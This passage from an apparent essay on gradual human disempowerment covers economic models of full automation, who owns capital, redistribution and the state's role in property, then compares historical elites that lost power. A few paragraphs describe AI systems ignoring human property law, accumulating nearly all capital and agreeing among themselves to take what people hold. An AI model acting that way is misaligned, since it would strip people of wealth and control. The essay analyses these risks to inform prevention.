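Without the tax, people get much richer in every case, but in the last case they end up owning very little of the economy. This would be relative disempowerment, though Millidge accepts that people could live in great comfort while it happened. With fifty-eight times as much wealth, they could buy much more medicine and entertainment, but they might not be able to buy more land, because the owners of the other 94 percent of capital could bid for it too.

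The result depends on the assumption that value leaks from people to AI at every doubling and never flows back. If people lost 40 percent of their capital once and then kept the full return on the rest, their share would stay at 60 percent. If the leak repeats at every doubling, their share keeps falling towards zero. A tax on AI income that gives some of the money back to people stops the fall, even at a fairly low rate. When people keep 90 percent of their return, a 10 percent tax holds their share above half. Davidson's case is therefore much stronger if governments can collect such a tax than if it relies on AI wages staying low.

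The calculation favors people in one respect, because it assumes they reinvest everything they keep. People who lived on their capital would have to spend some of the return. If they bought from AI businesses that invested the proceeds, this spending would dilute the human share just as a leak does.

### What economic models predict

Most economists who model full automation assume that people own the machines and ask what happens to wages. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into small tasks and rank them by the computing power a machine needs to do them. As technology improves, machines can do tasks further up the ranking. While enough tasks remain out of their reach, automation can raise wages, since workers are scarce and each has more machines to work with. Once machines can do almost everything, total output becomes

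*Y = A · (K + L)*

where *K* is the amount of capital, *L* the amount of labour and *A* a measure of productivity. A unit of labour then adds exactly as much as a unit of capital and earns the same, so the wage is stuck at *A* while capital keeps growing. When there are 9 units of capital for each unit of labour, wages make up a tenth of all income. When there are 99, they make up a hundredth.

Korinek and Suh simulate several paths to this point. In their baseline, machines learn to do every task within 20 years. Wages rise a little and then collapse before the last tasks are automated, after which the economy grows by 18 percent a year. At that rate, the ten doublings in the table would take about 42 years. If machines learn every task within five years, wages collapse after about three. On another path, a burst of automation leaves behind a long list of harder tasks. Wages collapse at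 first but start to recover around the ninth year, when there are enough machines to make workers scarce again. These dates depend on the automation speeds Korinek and Suh chose, so they illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts.

They also find that societies could keep wages growing by reserving enough jobs, such as those of judges and priests, for people. But in a version of their model where production needs something nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals, wages fall to the level of the return on capital even if some tasks always remain for people.

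*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) comes to a similar conclusion from a different model, in which wages settle at the cost of the computing power that could do the same work, and their share of gross domestic product falls towards zero. People may keep some jobs, but only ones that growth does not depend on. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes one assumption. Moving around and handling objects are easy for people but can take far more computing power than mathematics. If the difference is large enough, people could keep doing essential physical work for a long time, and their share of income would stay above zero during that time.

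The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel are more interested in who would own everything. In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow without limit, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns on their savings. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel say they think he was wrong about the past. Extra hammers are of little use without extra workers, so when the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose. Suppose 100 machines earn $10 each, or $1,000 in total. If adding another 100 pushes the return down to $4, all 200 earn only $800. If robots could do the extra work, the return might fall only to $9, and the 200 machines would earn $1,800. Inequality would then no longer correct itself as the rich accumulated capital. Trammell and Patel expect nearly all income to go to owners of capital eventually,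 and an ever larger part of it to those who start out rich and spend least.

The economist Brian Albrecht argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that almost all income would go to capital only under one of two extreme conditions. Either machines are perfect substitutes for people, so that people have no comparative advantage in anything, or the return on capital stays high enough to make saving worthwhile no matter how much capital there is. Rapid progress makes the second condition harder to meet, because it makes last year's hardware obsolete and investors want compensation for the loss. Capital's share of income might instead rise to 50, 60 or 70 percent and settle there. A tax on capital would then hurt workers by leaving them fewer machines to work with.

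Restrepo's model and Korinek and Suh's show that wages can shrink to almost nothing as a share of income if machines can do all the work that matters. Albrecht's objection concerns whether that will happen and how long an intermediate stage might last. Even at 70 percent, far more would depend on what people own than it does now. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) makes the same point about individual households. In its model, automation reduces wages, but a household can still be better off if it holds enough claims on the machines.

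Economists disagree about which machines will earn high returns. Growiec and colleagues separate AI software from the chips and robots it runs on. In their model, income from software may soar at first, but software is easy to copy, so hardware eventually becomes scarce and nearly all income goes to its owners. Korinek and Suh expect computing hardware to earn very high returns only until enough of it exists, after which it earns no more than other capital. If economists cannot agree on this, an ordinary saver has little hope of picking the right asset, which supports Millidge's point about new forms of capital.

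Growiec and colleagues also consider an economy in which AI systems own and accumulate capital alongside people. Growth speeds up, but all the extra growth goes to the AI systems, and people's share of the economy shrinks toward zero. Inequality among people might decline. In this model, the outcome for people is the same whether AI systems or foreigners own the rest.

### Who owns capital now

Humanity could keep all its capital while most people had almost none. According to Trammell and Patel, the richest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of the listed shares that households hold, and the poorer half own 1 percent. If these shares paid $100 per household on average, the average would be $5,400 in the top 1 percent and $2 in the poorer half. About 42 percent of Americans own no shares, and about a quarter have no wealth or owe more than they own.

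Homes make up about half of what the poorer half of Americans own. Trammell and Patel expect homes to be a poor investment in an automated economy. A cheap house produces nothing that AI needs, and much of a city home's value comes from being near other people and their jobs. The firms likely to gain most are often closed to small investors, and private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent now.

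Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before taxes and benefits. Trammell and Patel estimate that it would rise to about 0.75 if all income came from capital and everyone's wealth earned the same return. They think 0.95 is more likely because small owners hold assets that would earn lower returns, and that figure doesn't include any further increase from the rich saving more. The highest Gini coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

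Income gaps between countries could also become lasting. Poor countries have been catching up because imported machinery makes their plentiful workers more productive. If machines can run without workers, each country's income depends on how much capital it already has. A poor country might still have minerals to sell, but natural resources bring in only about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners own many of those in the developing world.

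People without capital would need someone to give them either an income or the capital itself. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that in such a rich economy a very small tax would keep everyone in comfort. But he says that once these people have no leverage, any such payment is charity, whether from a government or a rich individual.

A basic income would leave them exposed to cuts, like the woman whose payment was halved. Owning capital would give them a claim that did not depend on each year's budget. Davidson suggests that the state give everyone some money, require them to invest it and let them spend only the yearly return. Growiec and colleagues survey similar schemes under the name universal basic capital. They insist that nobody should be able to sell or accumulate these holdings, because otherwise ownership would soon concentrate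 again. They also note that a large enough tax on capital, paid out equally, could give people the same incomes as equal ownership. But a few people would still own the capital, and they would have a strong incentive to hide it, move it abroad or campaign against the payments.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) compares taxes on wealth with taxes on income in a simulated economy. Wealth taxes cut the Gini coefficient for wealth from about 0.63 to about 0.15, even though owners avoid some of the tax and move capital abroad. An income tax that pays for a basic income leaves wealth about as unequal as before. These figures depend on how strongly the modellers let owners react, but one would expect the contrast, since a basic income gives people money to spend without changing who owns the machines. In the simulation, a government that promises a basic income but taxes too little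 also falls into debt that grows faster than the economy.

Moving capital abroad could be much easier in an automated economy. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax. The investor leaves the old machines in place and puts all new investment in the low-tax country. At a return of 5 percent a year, the investor has twice as much capital there as in the high-tax country after about a decade. At 100 percent, this takes less than a year. Factories that need no skilled workers can also go almost anywhere. Trammell and Patel therefore think that taxing capital heavily would require an agreement among most of the world's governments, and that any country that stayed out might grow too powerful for the others to punish.

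### Why property needs a state

A share is an entry in a register, and it pays a dividend because managers follow the law and a court can have the company's assets seized if they refuse to pay. Kulveit warned Davidson that people in Britain and the United States see property rights as very stable and forget that a state has to enforce them. He argued that even more would depend on the state if everyone lived on capital.

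Davidson asked why, since property already depends completely on the state. The reply was that theft does limited damage to someone who can still earn a wage. Suppose one woman earns $40,000 from her job and $10,000 from shares, while another receives $50,000 from shares alone. If the government confiscates all shares, the first loses a fifth of her income and the second loses all of hers.

Automation might also make confiscation more tempting. A government that seizes a company today risks losing the managers and engineers who know how to run it. If AI systems ran the company, they could keep running it for the government and produce as much as before, without any help from the former owners.

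Trammell and Patel are more optimistic about redistribution, as long as democracy lasts. They argue that governments would no longer have to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work, and that voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. They acknowledge that a state with a robotic army could suppress a revolt more easily, but argue that people might keep some power because the ability to cause destruction could remain widespread. In a comment under their essay, Kulveit replied that weapons such as engineered viruses are a much greater threat to people than to a state that runs on machines. He added that if the threat did work, governments would have another reason to fear free citizens.

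AI systems also might not respect human property at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, ridicules the idea that human property law would bind a superintelligent AI. Mowshowitz quotes this view in *Dos Capital* and adds that giving AI systems their own property rights might not help. Some people propose this to give AI a stake in the legal system. Mowshowitz expects that AI systems would then come to own nearly everything, and that they could agree to honour one another's claims while taking what people had left. Powerful groups have often treated rich but weaker groups this way. An AI that reliably obeyed the law would remove this danger, but the owners would still depend on whoever made the law.

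### Ownership without control

Shareholders can also lack control even when courts uphold all their rights. Meta, which owns Facebook and develops AI models, has two classes of shares. The shares the public can buy carry one vote each, while the other class, held mostly by its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, carries ten votes per share. If a company had 100 shares and its founder owned 13 with ten votes each, the founder would have 130 votes. The other 87 shares, with one vote each, would have 87 votes in total, so their owners would lose even if they all voted the same way.

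A structure like this may protect a company's long-term aims from investors who want quick profits. But it could also leave a public shareholder with a growing income from an AI company and practically no influence over what it builds.

In such a company, a person still holds the power that the public shareholders lack. Millidge worries that AI managers could leave even a company's founders with little to decide. Like the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model, an owner who cannot judge a proposal can reject it but has no good way to choose a better one. Davidson again answers that the owner could ask an AI adviser she trusts. The adviser would help her earn more and might warn her when managers acted against her interests, but she would need enough votes to act on the warning.

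Capital income can pay for the same things as a wage, but it gives most people less bargaining power. When nurses strike, the hospital has to respond because patients need care. When a small shareholder objects to a company's conduct, she can sell her shares, but the company carries on with a different owner. If enough shareholders sell, the share price falls and the company finds it harder to raise money. But a company that funds its growth from profits, as Millidge expects many of the fastest-growing ones to do, could largely ignore the fall in its share price.

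## Ruling groups that lost power and kept wealth or titles

Some ruling groups have lost power but continued to live comfortably on property, state payments or the prestige of a title. Their histories are the closest thing to a test of whether wealth lasts after other kinds of influence are gone. One of Kulveit's co-authors included Meiji Japan, Company rule in India and the fall of the British aristocracy among historical cases that might shed light on gradual disempowerment. Kulveit uses the English monarchy as an example.

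### The British landed aristocracy

In the 1870s about 7,500 families owned four fifths of the land in the British Isles, according to a review in The New York Review of Books of David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990). Peers could block bills in the House of Lords, and in 1880, 394 of the 652 members of the House of Commons came from the nobility or gentry. Younger sons found posts in the army, the Church and the civil service.

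Cannadine begins with the collapse of British rents and land values after railways reached the North American prairies in the late 1870s and cheap grain arrived during a run of bad harvests. The political defeat came a generation later. After the Liberals won power in 1906, the Lords blocked many of their bills. In 1909 David Lloyd George, the finance minister, proposed new taxes on land and high incomes to pay for warships and old-age pensions, and the Lords rejected the whole budget. The Parliament Act 1911 ended the Lords' power to stop money bills and let them delay most others by only two years. The Lords passed the act because the king had agreed to create enough new peers to outvote them.

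Between the two world wars, barely a tenth of the members of the House of Commons came from landed families. Elected county councils had taken over local government from landowning magistrates. The top rate of tax on inherited estates rose from 8 percent in 1894 to 40 percent in 1920 and 80 percent by 1950.

Many owners sold their land. In 1921 a trade magazine, the *Estates Gazette*, announced that a quarter of the land in England and Wales had changed hands in four years. *England Changing Hands*, a conference paper on these sales, puts that at 6 to 8 million acres if the claim is accurate. But the claim may be inaccurate. The historian Lawrence Stone, reviewing Cannadine's book in the London Review of Books, quotes a 1925 article in the same magazine that gave the period as about fourteen years, and asks how its author could have known. Stone accepts that the sales were massive but complains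 that the book has thousands of figures about individuals and hardly any statistics. In Ireland the change was greater. According to The Spectator (1990), a government policy of helping tenants become owners had affected the landlords of around 11 million acres by 1914.

Bond and Morton (2024), in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, used probate records, which give the value of what a person leaves at death, to test whether the aristocracy lost its wealth. They found records for 3,074 of the 4,014 hereditary peers who died in that period. Farmland lost almost two thirds of its value in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, but personal wealth fell only among peers who inherited their titles after about 1920. The average peer left £11.9 million in 2018 money, and the median peer was a millionaire throughout. Bond and Morton infer that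 many families had moved money out of land well before the farming crisis.

They also found that peers lost ground at about the same time as other rich people. The richest 1 percent held about 70 percent of British wealth around 1900 and less than 20 percent in the early 1980s. Their earlier paper, *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), dates the serious decline even later, to the Second World War. It adds that rich businessmen with new titles raised peers' average wealth between the wars, which hid the losses of older families.

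These figures leave out land held in family settlements, the legal arrangements that kept great estates together, so they can't show that the estates survived. They also cover only peers, and Stone thinks most of the small squires were finished, financially and politically, by the 1920s. If the peers' personal fortunes were intact in 1911, their wealth did not prevent them from losing their veto, and Parliament went on to tax that wealth afterwards. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people lose their economic role first and political influence afterwards. For the peers, the political loss probably did more to cause the economic loss than the reverse.

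Almost nobody outside Ireland died as Britain's hereditary peers lost power. The New York Review's critic thinks they went quietly mainly because they could keep their seats in the House of Lords, an agreeable club, and imagine that they still had a voice. Most kept those seats until the House of Lords Act 1999, which removed 667 hereditary peers and left 92. According to the House of Lords Library, the rest lost their right to sit on 29 April 2026, though the government let some of them return as life peers.

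A few of the richest families have done very well. Farming became profitable again after 1960, tourists paid to see the great houses, and the price of old paintings soared. Stone describes a Duke of Buccleuch who divided his year between three country seats and a London house, much as his ancestors had, but with far fewer servants and no political influence.

### Why heirs stayed rich

Heirs may stay rich because they inherit money, or because they inherit whatever made their ancestors good at acquiring it. *How Long do Wealth Shocks Persist?* (Clark and Cummins, 2025) uses differences in family size to separate these explanations. English couples did not limit births within marriage before 1880, so the number of children who shared a rich man's money was largely a matter of luck. The couple's ages and the husband's status explain only 7 percent of the variation in family size. Richard Pulteney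 left £500,000 in 1874, and the twelve children who outlived him left an average of £27,000 each. Edward Cazalet left £346,000 in 1883 and had one son, who died with £652,000.

Clark and Cummins then followed the descendants. When twice as many children shared an inheritance, each child died with about 22 percent less wealth. Among the grandchildren the gap was about 10 percent, too small to distinguish from chance, and among the great-grandchildren it had disappeared. Yet the great-grandchildren of richer men were still clearly richer than other people. Across six generations, the correlation between men's wealth was 0.32, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. If inherited money had caused this lasting advantage, the benefit of having few siblings should have lasted just as long. Clark and Cummins conclude that rich families mainly handed down abilities and habits.

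An earlier study by the same pair, *Surnames and social mobility in England, 1170–2012*, tracked rare surnames among students at Oxford and Cambridge. It estimated the correlation between parents' and children's status at 0.70 to 0.90. At a correlation of 0.80, about a third of a family's advantage remains after five generations.

The evidence on family size does not show that the heirs were unusually able, because good schools, useful friends and a well-known name would produce the same pattern. It also applies less to dukes than to rich families in general. A great estate usually went whole to the eldest son, so the number of siblings he had mattered less. In this sample, by contrast, eldest sons died only about 10 percent richer than their younger brothers.

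### The English monarchy

English kings lost their power much earlier, and far more people died in the process. Charles I ruled for eleven years without a parliament and later fought a civil war against Parliament that, by common estimates, killed close to 200,000 people in England. Parliament's side executed him in 1649 and abolished the monarchy. His son returned as king in 1660, but in 1688 William of Orange landed with an army, many of James II's officers changed sides, and James fled. The Bill of Rights of 1689 barred the monarch from raising taxes or keeping a peacetime army without Parliament's consent.

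Later monarchs still chose their ministers, but lost this power so gradually that the loss is hard to date. In 1783 George III dismissed a government that had a majority in the Commons, and the man he picked to replace it, William Pitt the Younger, won the election the next spring. In 1834 William IV tried much the same thing, but his choice, Robert Peel, failed to win a majority, and within months the king had to take back the ministers he had dismissed. No British monarch has dismissed a government since. The king's legal right to appoint ministers was the same in 1834 as in 1783, but reformers had reduced the number of paid posts the Crown could hand out, and the Reform Act of 1832 had abolished many seats that a single patron controlled.

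Kulveit has in mind rulers who lost power but kept their titles. The British tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and it descends from officials who collected customs in the thirteenth century. The king then had a large say in what people paid and could spend the money. Today he has almost no say, although the money is still collected in his name.

A commenter under Davidson's post replied that kings did not lose power through any subtle process. One king was executed and another was deposed, the American colonies won their independence in a war, and the French beheaded Louis XVI. In the commenter's account, later British kings gave way when Parliament asked because they wanted to keep their castles and their lives. On this view, the equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover of some countries followed by the peaceful surrender of others, which is much closer to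 the older fear of a sudden seizure of power.

The commenter is right that force decided who controlled taxes and troops in the seventeenth century, and fear of revolution also helped pass the Reform Act. But Peel lost an election without anyone having to threaten William IV. The slow loss Kulveit describes did happen, though only after the monarchy had lost any army or income it could use against Parliament.

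The same commenter granted that persuasion played some part. Most of the best writers were commoners. Kings and nobles read them, and some readers came to believe that the people deserved more power. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire because no equally witty writer was defending the aristocracy. Kulveit and colleagues fear a similar effect from a culture that AI systems produce.

The British royal family today is rich but has no effective power over policy. James II's descendants did worse. They lived in exile, supported largely by foreign courts, and their supporters' risings in 1715 and 1745 both failed.

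### The samurai

The samurai, a hereditary class of warriors, ruled Japan from 1603 to 1867 and made up roughly one in twenty of its people. They lost their legal privileges in less than a decade. In 1868 samurai from a few domains overthrew the shogun, the country's military ruler, in the name of the Meiji emperor. The new government abolished the domains in 1871, began conscripting commoners in 1873, and banned wearing swords in 1876. The lords of Tsushima also lost their role in diplomacy with Korea. According to Samurai Archives' *Meiji period*, all official dealings between the two countries had run through these lords, whom the Korean king regarded as his vassals. When their domain disappeared, the Korean court refused to deal with the new government.

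Samurai had lived on hereditary stipends, and the government could not afford them. In 1873 and 1874 it offered to exchange them for cash and bonds, and about a third of those eligible accepted. In 1876 it converted the rest by force, into bonds worth 174 million yen. A lord with one of the largest stipends received bonds worth five years' income at 5 percent interest, so his yearly income fell to

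*5 × 0.05 = 0.25*

or a quarter of what it had been. A samurai with one of the smallest received fourteen years' income at 7 percent, which left him with 98 percent. But the lord was still rich, while the poor samurai's stipend had already shrunk in earlier cuts, and inflation soon reduced what his fixed interest could buy. Lords pooled their bonds to found a large bank, and the new bonds helped banking to spread across the country.

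In 1877 Saigō Takamori, a leader of the 1868 revolution, led a samurai revolt in south-western Japan. A largely conscript army defeated it by September. The samurai had lost their monopoly of arms four years earlier, and after this defeat nobody tried to recover their privileges by war.

*Making reform and stability compatible with each other*, an article on how the Meiji state redeployed the old elite, explains why so few of that elite fought the change. The revolution had already destroyed their bargaining position, and they were uncertain what would come next, so they accepted the change as long as their group was among the better treated of those that had lost their privileges. The revolutionaries were themselves low-ranking samurai. Many former samurai lost their legal privileges but were still useful as officials, army officers, policemen and teachers. The lords joined a new nobility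 with seats in an upper house, until the constitution of 1947 abolished noble titles. By then a steep tax on wealth had also broken up many of the great fortunes.

### Indian princes

Indian rulers gave up their armies and foreign policy first, often in return for protection. From 1798 the East India Company, a British trading company with its own army, pressed a standard treaty on one ruler after another, beginning with the Nizam of Hyderabad. The ruler paid for Company troops stationed on his territory, promised not to deal with other powers without the Company's consent, and accepted a British agent at his court. This made him safer from his neighbours and his own generals, but he depended on troops the Company commanded. Rulers who could not pay had to give up land. Awadh, in the north, surrendered about half its territory in 1801, and the Company annexed the rest in 1856.

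The annexation helped provoke the rebellion of 1857, which the British put down with great violence. The British Crown then took over from the Company and promised to leave the remaining rulers their territories, because it wanted them as allies. For ninety years the princes kept their titles, courts and incomes. Most also ran their states' internal affairs, with a British agent watching.

The Indian princes' usefulness ended when the British left in 1947. Independent India asked the princes within its borders to hand over defence, foreign affairs and communications, and within about two years it had absorbed more than 500 states entirely. Hyderabad held out until the Indian army invaded in 1948. In exchange for their states, the princes received tax-free yearly payments, which the constitution guaranteed.

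The princes' payments cost well under 1 percent of central government spending, but in 1970 Indira Gandhi's government tried to abolish them. Its bill narrowly failed in the upper house. The president then withdrew recognition from the princes, but the Supreme Court struck down his order. Gandhi won a large majority in the March 1971 election, and in December Parliament amended the constitution to end the payments. Unlike the woman whose government halved her payment, the princes had a legal right to theirs and a court willing to enforce it, but that delayed the loss by only about a year.

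Some families prospered afterwards by turning palaces into hotels or using their local standing to win elections. Members of the Scindia family, the former rulers of Gwalior, have served as ministers in India's national government. They recovered some political influence because their former subjects could vote for them.

### A warning or a reassurance?

Millidge reads the British story as a warning. The aristocracy owned most of the capital and controlled the political system, so it seemed perfectly placed when new industries needed enormous investments. Yet within one or two centuries it had become a minor force. In many countries aristocrats lost power peacefully, and the countries where they stayed in charge tended not to industrialise.

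Several readers of his essay thought the example supported the opposite conclusion, because the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Bond and Morton's figures support them for British peers. In most years the average peer was several times richer than the average member of the richest 1 percent.

Another commenter answered that peers are a tiny and unusual part of the nobility. England and Scotland had 322 peers between them when they united in 1707, while Europe as a whole had perhaps 3 to 4 million nobles in the eighteenth century, about 2 percent of its people. Clearly, 2 percent of Europeans don't live on rent from inherited land today. The comparison is imperfect because nobility was a legal class rather than a way of making a living, and many descendants of nobles are doubtless comfortable lawyers or bankers. Still, a few hundred surviving British titles can't show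 how the rest of Europe's nobility fared.

Distinguishing relative from absolute losses resolves much of this disagreement. Millidge is right that the aristocracy lost its command over land, Parliament and local government, and his critics are right that its heirs did not fall into poverty. Millidge also thinks that a modestly rich person today probably lives better than a powerful lord did several centuries ago. One commenter added that aristocrats had always been individuals without a shared plan to defend. Many profited from mines, railways and factories while their class lost power. People who profit from AI could similarly weaken everyone's position, including their own.

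### Elites that lost nearly everything

Groups that kept their wealth or titles are easier to study because researchers can still count their heirs. One of Millidge's readers asked about the French royal family, the Ottoman caliphs and the Qing dynasty, and complained that people notice the royals who survived and forget the others.

The French nobility also kept more of its wealth than people often assume. The Revolution abolished its privileges and titles, seized the land of those who fled, and executed more than a thousand nobles. But most noble families survived, many kept or bought back some of their land, and in 1825 the restored monarchy approved compensation for those who had lost theirs.

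In Russia, the Bolsheviks abolished private ownership of land in 1917 without compensation. Many landowners fled or died in the civil war, and the new constitution denied the vote to people who lived on income from property. In China, the Communists took the landlords' fields in the 1940s and early 1950s. Estimates of the number of landlords killed start in the hundreds of thousands. The survivors' children were labeled "landlords" for decades, which kept many of them out of universities and good jobs.

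When the last Qing emperor, Puyi, gave up the throne in 1912, China's new republic promised him a large yearly income and let him keep his title and the use of his palace. It paid irregularly, and in 1924 a warlord's soldiers drove him out of the palace.

An elite's fate seems to have depended less on how useful it still was than on who replaced it. Peasants could farm without a landlord in England as well as in Russia. But the businessmen and professionals who gained power in Britain owned property themselves, so they had reason to protect it. They taxed aristocratic estates without questioning the owners' right to them. The men who abolished Japan's samurai class were samurai themselves and found positions for many other samurai. The Bolsheviks and the Chinese Communists regarded landowners as enemies and had won power by force. A defeated elite kept its property as long as its successors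 believed in property rights, whether or not it could defend itself.

This pattern is rough because there are so few cases. It gives little reason to expect that human shareholders would be safe whatever government is in power, since the owners in Russia and China also had valid legal title to their property and still lost it.

### How AI differs

In all of these cases, the people who took power were human. They needed food, clean air and a livable climate, so a world that suited them was at least habitable for the people they displaced. In Britain, they also wanted much of what the aristocracy had. Between 1870 and 1914, a tenth of aristocrats' brides were American, eight leading families married into the Baring banking family, and rich brewers became peers. A banker whose daughter married an earl's heir had a stake in the earl's estate. AI systems don't need food or marry into families,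 and an economy built around them could expand over farmland or heat the air without harming them. This difference matters most if nobody remains in charge of AI. The histories are a better guide if a few people control it, because the new rulers would again be human.

The displaced elites could also work. If Clark and Cummins are right, British heirs stayed rich largely through abilities that a modern economy paid for. The samurai who became officials had skills that the new state lacked. People whose skills were worth less than a machine's would have only their inheritance, and in Clark and Cummins's data the effect of an extra inheritance was gone by the third generation after it.

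These elites also lost power partly because the economy and the army had come to need other people more. Factory workers, taxpayers and conscripts became harder to ignore, and most of the population gained from the change. AI would make most people less necessary at the same time, so the gains might not go to any large group. People could also lose influence much faster than the British aristocracy did. Its decline took more than a century, which gave families several generations to sell land, buy shares and train for professions.

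Other differences favour humanity. Developers can at least try to build AI systems that serve people, whereas nobody designed industrialists to look after dukes. Governments can also write protections before the systems become powerful. Mowshowitz points out that a very small tax could support everyone, but the Indian government stopped paying the princes even though they cost it very little.

| Group | Lost first | Kept at the time | Lost later |
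|---|---|---|---|
| British aristocracy | Its majority in the Commons and its veto in the Lords, between the 1880s and 1911 | Titles, seats in the Lords, large private fortunes | Many estates, mostly after 1918; the seats, in 1999 and 2026 |
| English monarchy | Independent control of taxes and the army, by 1689 | The crown, palaces, the choice of ministers | The choice of ministers, by 1835 |
| Samurai | Their domains and their monopoly of arms, 1871 to 1876 | Bonds and many official posts; noble titles for the lords | Much of the bonds' value, within a few years; noble titles, in 1947 |
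| Indian princes | Armies and foreign policy, from 1798 | Titles, incomes, internal rule | Internal rule, by about 1949; yearly payments and official titles, in 1971 |

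## Groups that had useful labour, wealth or votes but lacked other kinds of power

The ruling groups that lost power had held several kinds of influence at once, so it is hard to tell which kind protected them. Groups that held only one or two kinds are a better test. Serfs and enslaved people did work that their masters badly needed. The Jews of medieval England and the Asians of Uganda had money. The Cherokee had land, but white settlers had no use for their work. Retired people in rich democracies produce little, but they have votes and pension rights.

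### Scarce workers in eastern and western Europe

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions look after people because they depend on people's work. But this dependence did not protect workers everywhere after the Black Death, which killed about 40 percent of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century and made the survivors' labour much more valuable. Serfdom, which bound peasants to a lord's estate and made them owe him unpaid work or fees, then died out in England. In much of eastern Europe, lords later imposed it for the first time or made it harsher.

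In *The Causes of Slavery*, the economist Evsey Domar (1969) explained how a shortage of workers can lead to bondage. Where good land is free, a family can farm for itself. If it grows 100 sacks of grain a year, a landowner who wants to hire the family has to offer it nearly 100 sacks, so he gains almost nothing. But if the government forbids peasants to leave, the landowner can leave the family the 50 sacks it needs to live on and take the rest. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can never all exist together, although any two of them can.

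His main example is Russia. From the late fifteenth century Moscow fought long wars, and because it could not collect enough tax to pay its soldiers, it gave them estates. Peasants then moved away to newly conquered land along the Volga, and landowners competed for those who remained. Magnates could attract peasants with privileges, so they wanted peasants to be free to move. The soldiers kept losing workers to the magnates and wanted peasants barred from leaving. The magnates lost much of their power under Ivan the Terrible and in the civil wars that followed, and the government gave the soldiers what they wanted. Russian peasants, who had been free before 1550, were serfs a century later.

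Domar expected bondage to end when workers became plentiful. As the population grows and land runs short, wages fall until a free worker costs hardly more than a serf. Landowners then gain little by owning people, who "become free provided they stay poor". Something similar could happen if AI ran the economy and machines did all the work more cheaply than people. Hardly anyone would profit from forcing people to work, but people could no longer bargain with their labour.

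Domar admitted that his explanation was incomplete. The American North had free land and free farmers, so free land leads to serfdom only if a government helps landowners impose it. He could not say when a government would do so. He also could not explain why serfdom failed to return in England after the plague, though he suggested that English landowners were divided because those who had lost many peasants hoped to attract other landowners' peasants.

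Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, built a model that can produce either outcome. An employer can spend money on force, which includes guards, confiscated documents and friendly courts. A worker who refuses his offer ends up with

*u − g*

where *u* is what she could get elsewhere and *g* is the harm he can do to her before she gets away. The more harm he threatens, the worse the terms she will accept.

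In the model, the employer pays a wage only when the work succeeds, which happens with a probability *a* that rises with the worker's effort. An extra unit of force lets him cut the wage by one unit, which saves him *a* on average, so he keeps adding force until the next unit costs him *a*. Suppose *g* units of force cost *g*²/40 in total. The next unit then costs about *g*/20, so he chooses *g* = 20*a*. An employer who wants a success rate of 0.5 uses 10 units of force, and one who wants 0.8 uses 16. If *u* is 30, the first worker is left with 20 and the second with 14, so the worker whose effort is worth more to her employer is worse off.

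A shortage of workers affects the use of force in two opposite ways. It raises the price of what workers produce, which gives lords more reason to use force. It also raises *u*, what workers could get elsewhere, which gives lords less reason to use it. Suppose a peasant's output is worth 100 before a plague and she could get 40 elsewhere, a difference of 60. After the plague her output is worth 130. If nearby towns now offer her 90, the difference falls to 40 and her lord uses less force. If there are few towns and she could get only 50, the difference rises to 80 and he uses more. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think this is roughly what happened in Europe. Towns were stronger in the west than in the east, where they were few and weak, and western buyers kept the price of eastern grain high.

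The cost of force depends largely on the law. An employer who can legally own people needs to spend much less on guards than one who would go to prison for doing so. Political influence can therefore protect workers by making force more expensive, and other job offers protect them by raising *u*. A worker with neither political influence nor other job offers can become worse off by becoming more useful. The model takes the law as given, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky say that a full account would need to explain how employers get the state to help them.

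The decline of serfdom in England suggests that being able to leave matters. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2022) reports that about half of the English lived under serfdom in 1300 and about 35 percent in 1400, and that only a few thousand serfs remained by 1500. Landowners first tried to hold down wages by law, but each preferred paying the market wage to leaving his own fields empty, and their cooperation broke down over several decades. On 28 manors that the historian Mark Bailey studied, serfdom declined mainly because peasants moved away. The peasants had no votes, and the king's forces crushed their revolt in 1381, but they gained their freedom because another landowner or a town would take them in.

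Jedwab and colleagues also report a political explanation. Kings in western Europe increasingly paid for their armies with taxes and loans, so they could refuse nobles who wanted help keeping peasants from leaving. Weaker rulers in the east still needed nobles to fight for them. This explanation and the one about towns could both be true, and nobody has cleanly separated their effects.

Estonia provides unusually good evidence about the east. For *Contagious coercion*, Raster (2023) collected thousands of records of the work that Estonian serfs owed before and after three plagues. The last plague, from 1710 to 1712, killed more than half the population, but it hit some manors much harder than others nearby. Soil, distance to roads and population density did not predict which manors lost the most people, so the plague created a natural experiment.

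Lords demanded more forced labour from the survivors on manors that had lost more people. In 1732 they demanded an average of about 27 days a week for each *haken*, a unit of about 6 hectares. A household usually held a quarter to a half of a *haken*, so it owed 7 to 14 days a week and had to send more than one person. Where losses were one standard deviation larger, roughly the typical gap between a manor and the average, lords demanded about 2 more days a week per *haken*. A second estimate of the increase, based on recorded plague deaths, is about 5 days. The losses explain only a small part of the differences between manors, but demands rose after all three plagues. Klein and Ogilvie found a similar pattern in Bohemia, where villages with more land per worker had harsher serfdom.

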